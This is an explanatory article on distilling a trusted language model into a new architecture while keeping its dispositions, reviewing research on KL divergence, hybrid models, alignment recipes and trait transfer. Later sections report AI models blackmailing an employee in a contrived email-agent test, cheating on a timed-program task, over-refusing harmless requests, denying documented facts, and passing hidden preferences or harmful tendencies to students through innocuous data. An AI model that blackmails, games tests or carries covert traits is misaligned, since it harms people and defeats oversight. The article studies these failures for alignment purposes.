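# Distilling an aligned model into a new architecture to preserve its dispositions

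## What distillation copies and what a change of architecture alters

Distilling an aligned model into a new architecture is a proposed way to replace a language model without losing its good dispositions. A developer trusts its current model but wants to switch to a different network design, usually to make the model cheaper to run. The developer trains a new network, the student, to imitate the old one, the teacher. A network's architecture is the design of its computation, and its weights are the learned numbers used in that computation.

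A developer can copy a model's weights into its successor if the two have the same architecture. This fails if the architectures differ, because what a weight does depends on the calculation that uses it. Some of the old weights have no counterpart in the new network, and others would be used in a different calculation. The developer therefore has to transfer what the old model learned in training another way.

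### Dispositions and capabilities

A disposition is a stable tendency to act a certain way across situations, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting uncertainty. A capability is something a model can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" to mean much the same as disposition, and illustrates how it differs from capability with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the best allocation when age and gender play no part, but it hands out responsibilities unfairly when they do, because it is biased rather than unskilled.

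Capability and propensity also affect measured success differently. More capability never lowers the chance of success, so the usual statistical model has that chance rise along an S-shaped curve. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only in a middle range. One of their test cases is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. A model with too much of it invents answers, and a model with too little declines questions it could answer. They raised and lowered each propensity in six families of language models, using questions easy enough that capability would not decide the result. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks held out from it.

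So a successor could match its predecessor on every capability benchmark but lack its caution, or be so cautious that it refuses half of what people ask.

### What the student sees of the teacher

The idea that a network's knowledge can move to a different network goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the network could change form and keep that knowledge. They proposed treating it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, any network that computes the same mapping has the same knowledge, whatever its weights or architecture.

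A language model takes in text and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Refusals, hedges and lies all come from these probabilities, so a student that matched the teacher's probabilities after every possible text would have all of the teacher's dispositions in its written behavior. Training can cover only some of those texts, and most of the difficulty comes from how the student behaves on the rest.

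Distilling a language model means training the student on the teacher's written answers or on its next-token probabilities. Written answers supply hard labels, which show the student only the token the teacher produced at each position. The full probabilities are soft labels. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so both kinds of label eventually lead to the same objective. Hard labels take more samples to get there, because a token with a probability of 1% appears about once in a hundred samples from the same position, and in long texts the same position rarely recurs.

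Hinton and colleagues showed that small probabilities can contain a lot of information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but many times the chance of being a carrot, and the ratio reveals something about how the classifier generalizes. In their experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized most of the 3s in the test, because it had learned about them from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. After the researchers raised a single parameter, the student's bias toward answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right.

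The result shows that a teacher's outputs on one subject can carry information about another. These students were small image classifiers, though, so it doesn't prove anything about the dispositions of language models.

### Measuring the distance between student and teacher

Training needs a number that says how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With P for the teacher and Q for the student, the forward version is

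D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all tokens x. The reverse version, D(Q ‖ P), swaps the two letters. Both equal zero when the distributions match and are positive otherwise.

Suppose a user asks a medical question on which the evidence is mixed, and only three opening words are possible. Here are a teacher and two imperfect students, with natural logarithms:

| | "Probably" | "Perhaps" | "Definitely" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
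|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.597 |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.329 | 0.233 |

For the broad student, the forward sum is 0.60 log(0.60/0.45) + 0.39 log(0.39/0.30) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.25), or 0.173 + 0.102 − 0.032. The reverse sum is 0.45 log(0.45/0.60) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.39) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.01), or −0.129 − 0.079 + 0.805.

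The broad student is the better copy by forward KL, even though it opens with "Definitely" 25 times as often as the teacher. Forward KL weights each term by the teacher's probability, and the teacher almost never uses that word, so the error adds little to the total. Reverse KL weights each term by the student's own probability, so the same error adds much more. The narrow student, which has lost most of the teacher's "Perhaps", scores better on this measure. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) describes forward KL as penalizing a student for leaving out what the teacher does, and reverse KL as penalizing it for putting probability where the teacher has none. Researchers call these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking.

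The choice of KL direction matters only if the student cannot match its teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that both directions have the same optimum and push the student the same way near it, but push it differently farther away. At an optimum of forward KL, the student's average entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, equals the teacher's entropy plus any remaining divergence. A student that cannot match its teacher therefore ends up with more spread-out probabilities. This does not necessarily make it more cautious, since the more spread-out student in the table is the one that says "Definitely".

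The proof requires only a softmax output and a student that has finished training, so it covers recurrent students as well as transformers. It also covers ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers, which amounts to minimizing forward KL using samples from the teacher. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, more commonly uses reverse KL.

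### Attention and the fixed-size state

How close a student can get depends partly on what its layers can compute. Most current language models are transformers, which rely on attention layers. An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query (what to look for), a key (a label to match against) and a value (the content to pass on). To process token t, the layer compares its query with the key of every token so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

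yₜ = Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ proportional to exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of a key. The exponential makes a good match count for far more than a mediocre one, so the layer can pick out a single word from many pages back. For this it must keep every earlier key and value. As *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains, the store grows by one entry per token, and each new token has to interact with all of it. The total work therefore grows with the square of the text's length.

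A recurrent layer keeps a summary instead. State-space models such as Mamba work this way, and so do the various forms of "linear attention". Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, write the common pattern as

Sₜ = FₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

Here S is the recurrent state, a square grid of numbers. When a token arrives, the layer multiplies the old grid by F, a matrix computed from that token that typically weakens part of what the grid held. It then adds a grid of the same size, made by multiplying each entry of the new key by each entry of the new value. The layer reads from the state by multiplying it by the current query. The state stays the same size however many tokens the layer processes.

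Recurrent layers need much less memory than attention layers on long texts. Merrill, Li and colleagues calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) that at 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in their 7-billion-parameter configuration stores 512 mebibytes, or 128 if groups of attention heads share their keys and values. The recurrent layer they used stores 1.05 mebibytes. Speed also improves, at least on very long texts. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear, a mostly recurrent model, takes 1.84 milliseconds per output token, compared with 11.48 for an efficient form of full attention.

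The forgetting follows from the same formula. In the simplest case, F changes nothing and the state is the sum of all the key-value products. Reading it with a query q then returns Σ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ, the sum of every stored value weighted by how well its key matches the query. To retrieve one value cleanly, the other keys must be at right angles to the query. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles to one another, so beyond that number of stored tokens the values must interfere with each other, and there is no exponential to sharpen the match. Fading old entries through F reduces the interference but loses the entries. Some designs, such as Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Merrill and colleagues used, are more selective and partly erase what the state holds under an incoming key before writing the new value. The state is still finite, however, and recurrent models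 still struggle to copy and recall.

### Why developers mix the two

A hybrid keeps some attention layers for exact recall and uses recurrent layers for the rest. The largest open-weight example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 recurrent layers out of 93 and describes the overall design as a push for efficiency. In the November 2026 update, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept all 69 recurrent layers and limited each query in the other 24 to at most 2,048 selected positions.

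Switching to a hybrid architecture can improve a model's abilities as well as reduce its cost. Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and made it closely comparable to an existing transformer, Olmo 3 7B. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test of long-context ability at 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context. That comparison somewhat favors the hybrid, because most of Olmo 3's attention layers see only a limited window of recent text. The researchers also proved that a hybrid can solve certain formal problems about evaluating code that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. A hybrid successor would therefore find some computations easier than a transformer does and others harder, and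 a disposition could depend on either kind.

Some developers have not switched to hybrids. The developers of Mellum 2, a model that runs inside programming editors, tried hybrids and found them markedly slower on short single requests, which are most of what Mellum 2 handles. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the gap to immature software and predicts that the gap will shrink.

### Three kinds of successor

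"Distilling into a new model" covers three situations that differ in what the student has before the teacher's lessons begin.

In a conversion, the developer builds the student from the teacher's weights. Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3 transformers by replacing three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers, into which they copied the query, key, value and output weights. They also kept the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a model's weights. The procedure used 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the number used to pretrain Qwen3. They caution that the procedure may weaken alignment behaviors, and that existing conversion methods share this problem.

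A developer can instead pretrain the new architecture from scratch and then distill the teacher into it. Olmo Hybrid and Kimi K3 show that networks pretrained this way can be strong models. Pretraining gives the network language and knowledge, but it has none of the teacher's weights, so it can acquire the teacher's dispositions only through the training text and labels.

The remaining case, which much of the distillation literature studies, is another transformer with different starting weights. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to teach one with 1.4 billion. The two share an architecture, but *KDFP* notes that a separately pretrained student often represents things in a different space from its teacher, and Swift and Psounis had to train a translation matrix to compare the two. After 100 million tokens, standard distillation on outputs had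 barely changed the student's average score on nine capability benchmarks, from 0.4236 to 0.4232. Their method, which also matched internal activations, raised it to 0.4358.

Evidence from one of these cases may not hold for the others. If a converted model still refuses dangerous requests, the copied weights may be the reason, and a network pretrained from scratch has no such weights. A transformer student that picks up its teacher's honesty has full access to every earlier token, which a recurrent student lacks. Starting weights also matter for subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Most work on converted models measures capability, and most work on dispositions uses transformer students, so anyone arguing that a disposition will survive a change of architecture usually has to combine findings from two different kinds of student.

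## Deciding whether to distill or to repeat the alignment training

A developer that trusts its current model usually still has that model's alignment recipe, meaning the post-training data, objectives and steps that gave the model its dispositions. Instead of distilling, the developer could pretrain a base model (a network that has not yet been post-trained) with the new architecture and run the old recipe on it.

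Repeating the alignment training reuses a recipe that reflects what the developer intended, including corrections added when earlier versions went wrong, while distillation copies the behavior the training produced. Suppose a developer wrote examples to teach a model to admit uncertainty, and the model learned to do so about medicine but stayed overconfident about law. A new base model trained on the same examples might learn from the good legal ones what the old model didn't, but it might also learn less, since nobody tuned the recipe for it. A student distilled from the old model would pick up the caution about medicine and the overconfidence about law. If the distillation data included no questions about tax, the student's behavior there would depend on how it generalizes from the rest of the data.

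### The Olmo recipe on a hybrid

Comparing Olmo Hybrid with the transformer Olmo 3 7B, both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the closest thing to a controlled test of repeating a training recipe. The match is imperfect because Merrill and colleagues gave the hybrid a different learning-rate schedule, an improved data mix and a different method of extending its context. Still, Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) attributes most of the difference in the two models' predictions to architecture. The hybrid is better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, but its lead almost disappears when the next token is part of a phrase repeated from earlier in the text.

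Olmo 3's post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers of its own. Merrill and colleagues ran SFT on long reasoning traces, then SFT on answers without reasoning, then DPO, and stopped before reinforcement learning. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* lists no hybrid trained with reinforcement learning.

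They changed the data once, by adding examples of tool use to the reasoning stage. The other two stages used the same data as Olmo 3. Each cell below gives Olmo 3's score first and Olmo Hybrid's second:

| | Reasoning SFT | Instruction SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 / 80.5 | 67.1 / 71.9 | 69.1 / 73.6 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 84.1 / 84.6 | 51.0 / 47.3 | 69.3 / 57.3 |
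| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 / 66.2 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 23.5 / 10.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.9 / 80.4 | 81.7 / 81.5 | 82.0 / 80.5 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a model) | 43.9 / 49.0 | 21.8 / 25.6 | 43.3 / 56.3 |

The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge throughout, but DPO affected the two models very differently. Before DPO, they had the same AIME score. The same preference data then raised the transformer's score by 16.8 points and the hybrid's by 3.4, while the hybrid gained more on AlpacaEval. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, because *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that scores typically vary between runs by about half a point on AIME 2024 and 1.2 points on AlpacaEval.

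Part of the reason may lie in the DPO objective. In theory, the model that best fits a set of preferences is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the model that DPO starts from, r is a score for answer y to prompt x that the preference pairs imply, and β controls how far the model may move. The starting model remains in the formula, so two models trained on identical pairs are heading for different end points. SFT gives both models the same answers to imitate.

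Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid's scores fell sharply unless they turned off two optimizations in the program that generates text. They suspect that small rounding errors build up as a recurrent layer repeatedly updates its state. Storing the state at higher precision gave similar scores with one of the optimizations, compilation, turned back on. Without compilation, the hybrid's speed with a 32,000-token context dropped from 1,499 tokens per second per GPU to 654, compared with 1,247 for the transformer, though later software updates closed much of the gap.

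Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, called the results "mixed" in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. His best guess is that the hybrid is a different enough student to affect the results. Much of the early post-training data consists of answers from stronger models, and different base models probably need different teachers. Merrill and colleagues also expect adapting the data to help, and they name the numerical problems and the changed context extension as other possible causes. Nobody has run the experiments that would separate these explanations.

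The comparison has a large gap on dispositions, because none of the fifteen scores that Merrill and colleagues report at each stage measures safety or values. *Olmo 3* gives safety scores for the transformer at every stage, so the same scores for the hybrid would have allowed a direct comparison. The hybrid's checkpoints are public, so another group could still run the tests.

### When the base model changes the result

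More direct evidence on dispositions comes from base models that share an architecture but differ in their pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied Olmo 3's SFT stage (2.1 million examples) and DPO stage (150,000 preference pairs) to several such models, and the differences in alignment between them persisted.

Such differences can also stay hidden until later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) added safety text to the last part of one model's pretraining. After SFT, that model refused no more often than the others. But after all the models went through the same DPO, it had lost far less of its refusal behavior than they had. The same thing happened when the next stage was reinforcement learning. However, the model also refused more harmless requests that looked risky, and the effect faded as safety text became a smaller share of pretraining.

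A developer repeating a recipe could therefore find that the new model matches its predecessor after SFT but differs from it after the next stage. These experiments changed the data, so it is unknown whether a new architecture produces the same hidden differences in refusal. The AIME scores of the two Olmo models at least follow the same pattern.

### How much of the recipe matters

If most of a model's dispositions come from one stage of training, a developer has much less to repeat. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported in June 2026 that most of Gemini's dispositions do seem to come from one stage. The team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied SFT on Gemini's own data, and compared them with the production models.

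The tests covered decisions in alignment dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. In one test, the model had to speed up a program timed by a script it could not edit, and the team measured how often it cheated. The team also used automated graders to assess responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly across the tests.

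The team had expected a different result, and it limits its claim to current Gemini models. It also warns that many of the cases flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms. The result is also of limited use for a change of architecture, because each SFT-only model shared its pretraining with the production model it was compared to. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, so a developer can't use it to predict what the same SFT data would do to a different base model.

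An outside test of Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, had a similar result. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to its public checkpoints. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the instruction-SFT model 3.0%. DPO raised the rate again, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, was at 3.9%. On AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% for the final model.

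Later stages can matter more than this. *Olmo 3* reports safety scores for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning transformer, where higher is better. The model scored 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. When Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning to 2,300 steps, the score rose to 83.6. The reinforcement learning prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. A developer who repeated only SFT would have lost most of that gain.

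### Recipes that already contain distillation

In many recipes, another language model wrote the SFT answers, so training on them is a form of distillation. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ai2 used DeepSeek R1 to write the answers to chat and safety prompts, and QwQ-32B to write many of the answers for mathematics and code. The Olmo 3 models therefore learned to refuse dangerous requests partly from DeepSeek R1's refusals.

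The Olmo researchers knew that training on a teacher's answers could also pass on its traits, so they removed examples that mentioned other AI developers and reasoning that excessively reflected Chinese political values. Such filters catch only the traits that someone thought to look for. Gemini models have also inherited traits from a teacher, as the next section describes.

A developer who repeats a recipe may still be distilling, but from the models that taught the predecessor rather than from the predecessor itself. If Lambert is right that Olmo Hybrid needs different teachers, a student distilled from Olmo 3 would have the same problem.

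### Comparing the routes

Repeating the supervised stages takes little compute once a base model exists. The hybrid's two SFT stages used 51 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in pretraining, and almost all of the data already existed. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute. Merrill and colleagues estimated that generating the text for a full run at 32,000 tokens would take 93,900 GPU-hours for the hybrid with its slow settings, compared with 73,800 for the transformer. Tuning also takes compute. While Ai2 was developing the 7B reasoning recipe, evaluation alone used 10 to 20% of its compute budget.

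Distillation takes extra compute to run the teacher, and on-policy distillation also takes compute to generate text with the student. Conversion saves a large amount of compute because it reuses the old model's weights and so avoids a new pretraining run. But conversion doesn't require distilling the aligned model. A developer that kept the predecessor's base model could convert that instead and then repeat the alignment training on it.

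The main argument against distilling is that the predecessor has faults. Its answers include mistakes that nobody has noticed, and distillation treats them as correct. Repeating the alignment training gives the new model a chance to avoid faults that arose by accident in the old training run, but not those caused by the data or the rewards. It can also produce new faults, and the new model has no record of real-world use that would help reveal them.

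Both routes depend on the base model, but the dependence is easier to detect with distillation, because the developer can measure the divergence between student and teacher on any prompt. A developer who repeats the alignment training can also compare the new model's answers with the old one's, but someone has to judge whether a difference is a fault or an improvement.

A recipe is easier to audit before training than a teacher's outputs. Developers can search its examples, remove a category and train again to find out what that category did. In small-scale tests, Ai2 added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time to a fixed base mix. Developers could inspect a teacher's written answers in the same way, but the answers don't show why the teacher gave them. A refusal, for example, could be what the developer intended or an overgeneralization from something else. Next-token probabilities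 are even harder to inspect, since each position in the text has one for every token in the vocabulary.

### Distilling first and then training on preferences

A developer can also distill the predecessor and then repeat the preference training. Distillation supplies most of the behavior, and the preference pairs let the developer train the student away from known faults. *The Mamba in the Llama*, a conversion project covered in a later section, followed this order.

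Olmo 3 offers some evidence that preference training can still improve a model that has stopped benefiting from imitation, at least in capability. When Ai2 continued SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a 7B transformer's average score on ten capability tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same answers as the preferred halves of DPO pairs, with answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected halves, raised the average to 72.9.

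Preference training may undo some of what distillation achieved. Latif and colleagues found that DPO increased unsafe answers in both the instruction and the reasoning versions of Olmo 3. The way Ai2 made the preference pairs may have contributed. In the reasoning version, the preferred answer was always the larger model's, even on safety prompts, so the training rewarded ability whether or not that answer was safer. Pairs written to correct a particular disposition could work better, but nobody has measured how the distilled student responds to DPO, so the developer would need to test its dispositions before and after this step.

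### Conditions that favor each route

Repeating the alignment training makes most sense if the developer still has the full recipe, including the prompts, reward definitions and grader models. It is also the better choice if the predecessor has known faults that came from its training run and not from the data. It requires a good base model in the new architecture and enough time to retune each stage.

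Distillation is more attractive if the developer can no longer reproduce the original alignment training, for example because a model that wrote or graded the training answers has been withdrawn. It is also more attractive if the old model's behavior came from a long series of small fixes, or if the developer's trust in it comes more from years of watching it in use than from its training data. The developer must be able to sample the old model widely, especially in the situations where its dispositions matter most. A mix of distillation and alignment training suits a developer that trusts most of what the old model does, can name the exceptions, and has kept preference data that addresses them.

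## Choosing the teacher and finding the faults it will pass on

A developer that decides to distill usually already has a teacher, the model it trusts. It still has to choose which version of that model to use and find out what else a student will learn from it, because the teacher's ordinary answers pass on habits that nobody meant to teach.

Some of these habits are easy to see. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts, and the strongest teacher, Kimi K3, produced the weakest student. Kimi K3 reasons briefly, and its student seems to have picked up the brevity without the skill. One task asked for a reply in the voice of Mervin, a grumpy neighbor, to someone who had lost a screw. The student reasoned for 155 tokens and answered the practical question, but not in Mervin's voice. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution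 via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that eight transformer students also reproduced their teacher's sentence patterns, which remained after the researchers removed formatting markers that the students could have copied.

Dispositions can pass to a student in the same way. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to train two versions of the transformer Qwen3-32B. One learned to risk harming people when that helped it reach its goal, and the other learned to avoid the risk. Both then answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers as training data, which contained no harmful requests or refusals.

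Three smaller models, each built on a different base model, were trained on these answers and then tested on ManagerBench, which measures whether a model in charge of an operation will give up some of its goal to protect people. Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer, avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other teacher. The other two students' scores shifted in the same directions. The effect was weaker with a teacher from the Mistral family, and the students' refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern with either family.

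### Three traits in Gemini

If most of Gemini's dispositions come from SFT, as Google DeepMind found, the obvious way to remove a bad one is to delete the training answers that show it. This often works badly. In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published an investigation of the reasons, using three traits that Gemini has after SFT and that they did not find in other models:

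- **Date confusion.** Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is really 2026. The researchers gave it 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and an automated grader counted how often it expressed doubt.
- **Blackmail.** In a contrived test, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns of an employee's affair and could use it as leverage. The score is how often it does so.
- **Negative emotion.** The researchers told the model again and again that it was wrong, and a grader rated the intensity of its distress from 0 to 10.

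The experiment had to change the teacher while keeping everything else the same. Every run started from the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and used the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo 3's SFT data. One student trained on the original Olmo answers. Three others trained on new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, respectively.

Date confusion and blackmail both persisted when Flash learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it learned from the Olmo answers. Across the other teachers too, students tended to show more of a trait when their teacher showed more of it, but the rates didn't match closely. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more often, so a low rate in the teacher doesn't guarantee a low rate in the student.

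Olmo may have avoided blackmail only because of weak ability, since it almost never noticed the opportunity. Weak ability explains less about the Flash student trained on Olmo's answers, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Flash students and was the least likely to act on it when it did.

The pattern was different for negative emotion, which fell when Olmo's SFT prompts replaced Gemini's but hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. An Olmo base model trained on the Olmo data also showed much less negative emotion than Gemini Flash trained on the same data, so pretraining probably contributes.

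Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started training from different weights, so the traits passed between models that did not share an initialization. But the study did not test transfer between a transformer and a state-space model, so it doesn't show whether a change of architecture would have weakened the transfer.

### Deleting answers and replacing them

Engels and Nanda next looked for the answers that caused each trait. They picked out the 734 prompts on which either the Gemini answer or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and the 540 on which either answer involved roleplay. Then they trained Flash on Gemini's answers, substituting Olmo's in one of these groups at a time. Replacing the answers in the date group removed date confusion, and replacing those in the roleplay group removed blackmail. Training on Gemini's answers in just one of these small groups, with Olmo's everywhere else,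 was also enough to produce that group's trait.

Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. After a deletion, the student generalizes from the remaining answers, which the same teacher wrote, whereas a replacement gives it a different example to follow. The researchers also point out that replacing an answer changes the training data more than deleting one, so it should have a larger effect.

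Finding the right group of prompts took some guesswork, because few people would look for the source of blackmail in roleplay. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a part. In a mixture that otherwise used Olmo's answers, the blackmail rate also rose when Gemini answered just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, each of which at least one of the two models had refused.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the blackmail experiment with public models. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, a transformer that blackmailed almost every time, and the student was Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been through post-training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the student as a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. These are its blackmail rates when the scenario gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's:

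| Training data for the hybrid student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to about 20,000 Olmo prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with Qwen3.5-9B's answers to those 844 prompts | 8.7% |

The replacement removed most of the increase but not all of it. Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the new answers, blackmailed only 2.0% of the time.

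### Why deletion fails

Engels and Nanda's results count against several of the seven explanations they began with. Training on the Olmo answers produced an assistant without date confusion or blackmail, which rules out the explanation that pretraining had fixed those two traits in any assistant built on Gemini. Both traits also appeared after training on Olmo's prompts with answers written by Gemini. This counts against the explanation that the prompts caused them, either because they were peculiar or because they didn't settle the right behavior in the tests. The prompts may still be part of the cause of negative emotion.

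The researchers also considered subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated data. But that usually requires the teacher and student to have the same initialization, and these did not. They also expected a simple transfer to produce a more regular relation between the teachers' scores and the students' than they found.

Another group of explanations holds that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, or personas, and that SFT narrows down which one it plays. Gemini Flash might have been trained on text about Gemini during pretraining, learned from SFT that it is Gemini, and then adopted everything it associates with that name. The three traits responded differently to the same changes, which is evidence against the idea that they all come from a single "Gemini" character.

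Conmy tested a similar idea more directly, using a student that had picked up negative emotion from Gemma 3. After Conmy removed every training answer that mentioned Google or its models, the student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as negative.

Two explanations are still possible. The remaining answers may contain versions of the trait too mild for a grader to notice, and these could add up. Or the student may learn from the answers as a whole what sort of assistant would write them, and take on that assistant's other traits. In random mixtures of Gemini and Olmo answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Engels and Nanda count this as mild evidence for the second explanation, although many mild versions of the trait adding up would presumably produce the same smooth rise.

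A better grader would help if the trait came from mild traces in the answers, but it would help little if the trait came from their overall character. Some traits may not come from the teacher's answers at all. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an Olmo 3 7B transformer on a sample of about 25,000 of its SFT examples, then tried to filter out habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples most closely linked to that habit did not reduce it, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained that kind of phrase.

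Rosser and Lee's methods could find bad data when it was concentrated in one place. In a test where half the examples gave risky financial advice, a language model acting as judge found 97% of those examples, and removing the examples it flagged reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. They therefore suspect that most of the habits in the main experiment were already present before SFT, as part of assistant personas learned from earlier training data. Training on coding problems alone brought out several of these habits.

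Refusal was the exception, because the student did not learn it from coding problems, and removing the examples linked to refusal made the student refuse less. A developer that wants to keep its old model's refusals should therefore not rely on ordinary answers to transfer them.

### Transfer between families and architectures

Preferences can also pass between unrelated model families through ordinary-looking text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that transformer students acquired favorable attitudes toward a country, a religion and political leaders, even after filters had removed the answers that referred to them. Conmy questions how thorough the filters were, since answers about rain or fish and chips could still hint at Britain. If such hints explain the result, the transfer is easier to explain than subliminal learning, because models from any family can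 learn the same associations from human writing. Developers would still have a problem, since they can't delete every such hint.

Two more of Conmy's experiments crossed architectures, although Conmy did not design them to study that. In one, the transformer Gemma 3 27B taught Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a pretrained model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The student expressed more negative emotion than a control student taught by Llama 3.1 70B. Deleting every answer with any detectable negative emotion left the student's average score at 0.68 out of 10, and deleting about twice as many answers left it at 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs. Both scores are low, and most of the expressions were mild. In the other experiment, the same student did not pick up blackmail at all from its teacher, Gemma 4, which blackmailed nearly every time.

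The other experiment distilled a hybrid, the post-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, into a transformer, Llama 3.2 3B, using the same general prompts. The teacher denies many documented facts that are politically sensitive in China. A filter found only four China-related examples among 20,000. A student trained without those four still denied about 35% of the facts in the test, compared with 1% before training.

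So at least some unwanted dispositions can transfer between models with different architectures, in either direction. Nobody has trained a transformer and a hybrid on the same answers in a way that isolates the effect of architecture, so it is unclear whether a difference in architecture makes transfer less likely.

A fault may also fail to transfer in any given pairing. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a student that the company CTGT distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash for financial reasoning. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student's answer was that the evidence shows they existed. CTGT tested one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not transfer. The narrower subject matter, compared with the wide range of topics in Conmy's prompts, may have helped.

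### Profiling and correcting the teacher

Before generating any training data, the developer should give the teacher every behavioral test planned for the student, because capability and refusal benchmarks can miss large differences in behavior. Tang and Yen's two Qwen3-32B teachers scored 74.0% and 74.5% on a knowledge benchmark and complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of harmful requests, but on ManagerBench one avoided harm in 25% of scenarios and the other in 56%.

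A test that finds no fault is informative only if it could have detected one. Conmy found no date confusion in eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models, but the same test also found none in Gemini 3 Flash, even though Engels and Nanda had measured it in that model using more prompts. The language of the test also matters, since MiniMax M3 was unusually honest about China in English but much more censored in Mandarin. It also makes sense to measure related habits, such as a readiness to play roles, because a fault may be easier to trace to one of them than to examples of the fault itself.

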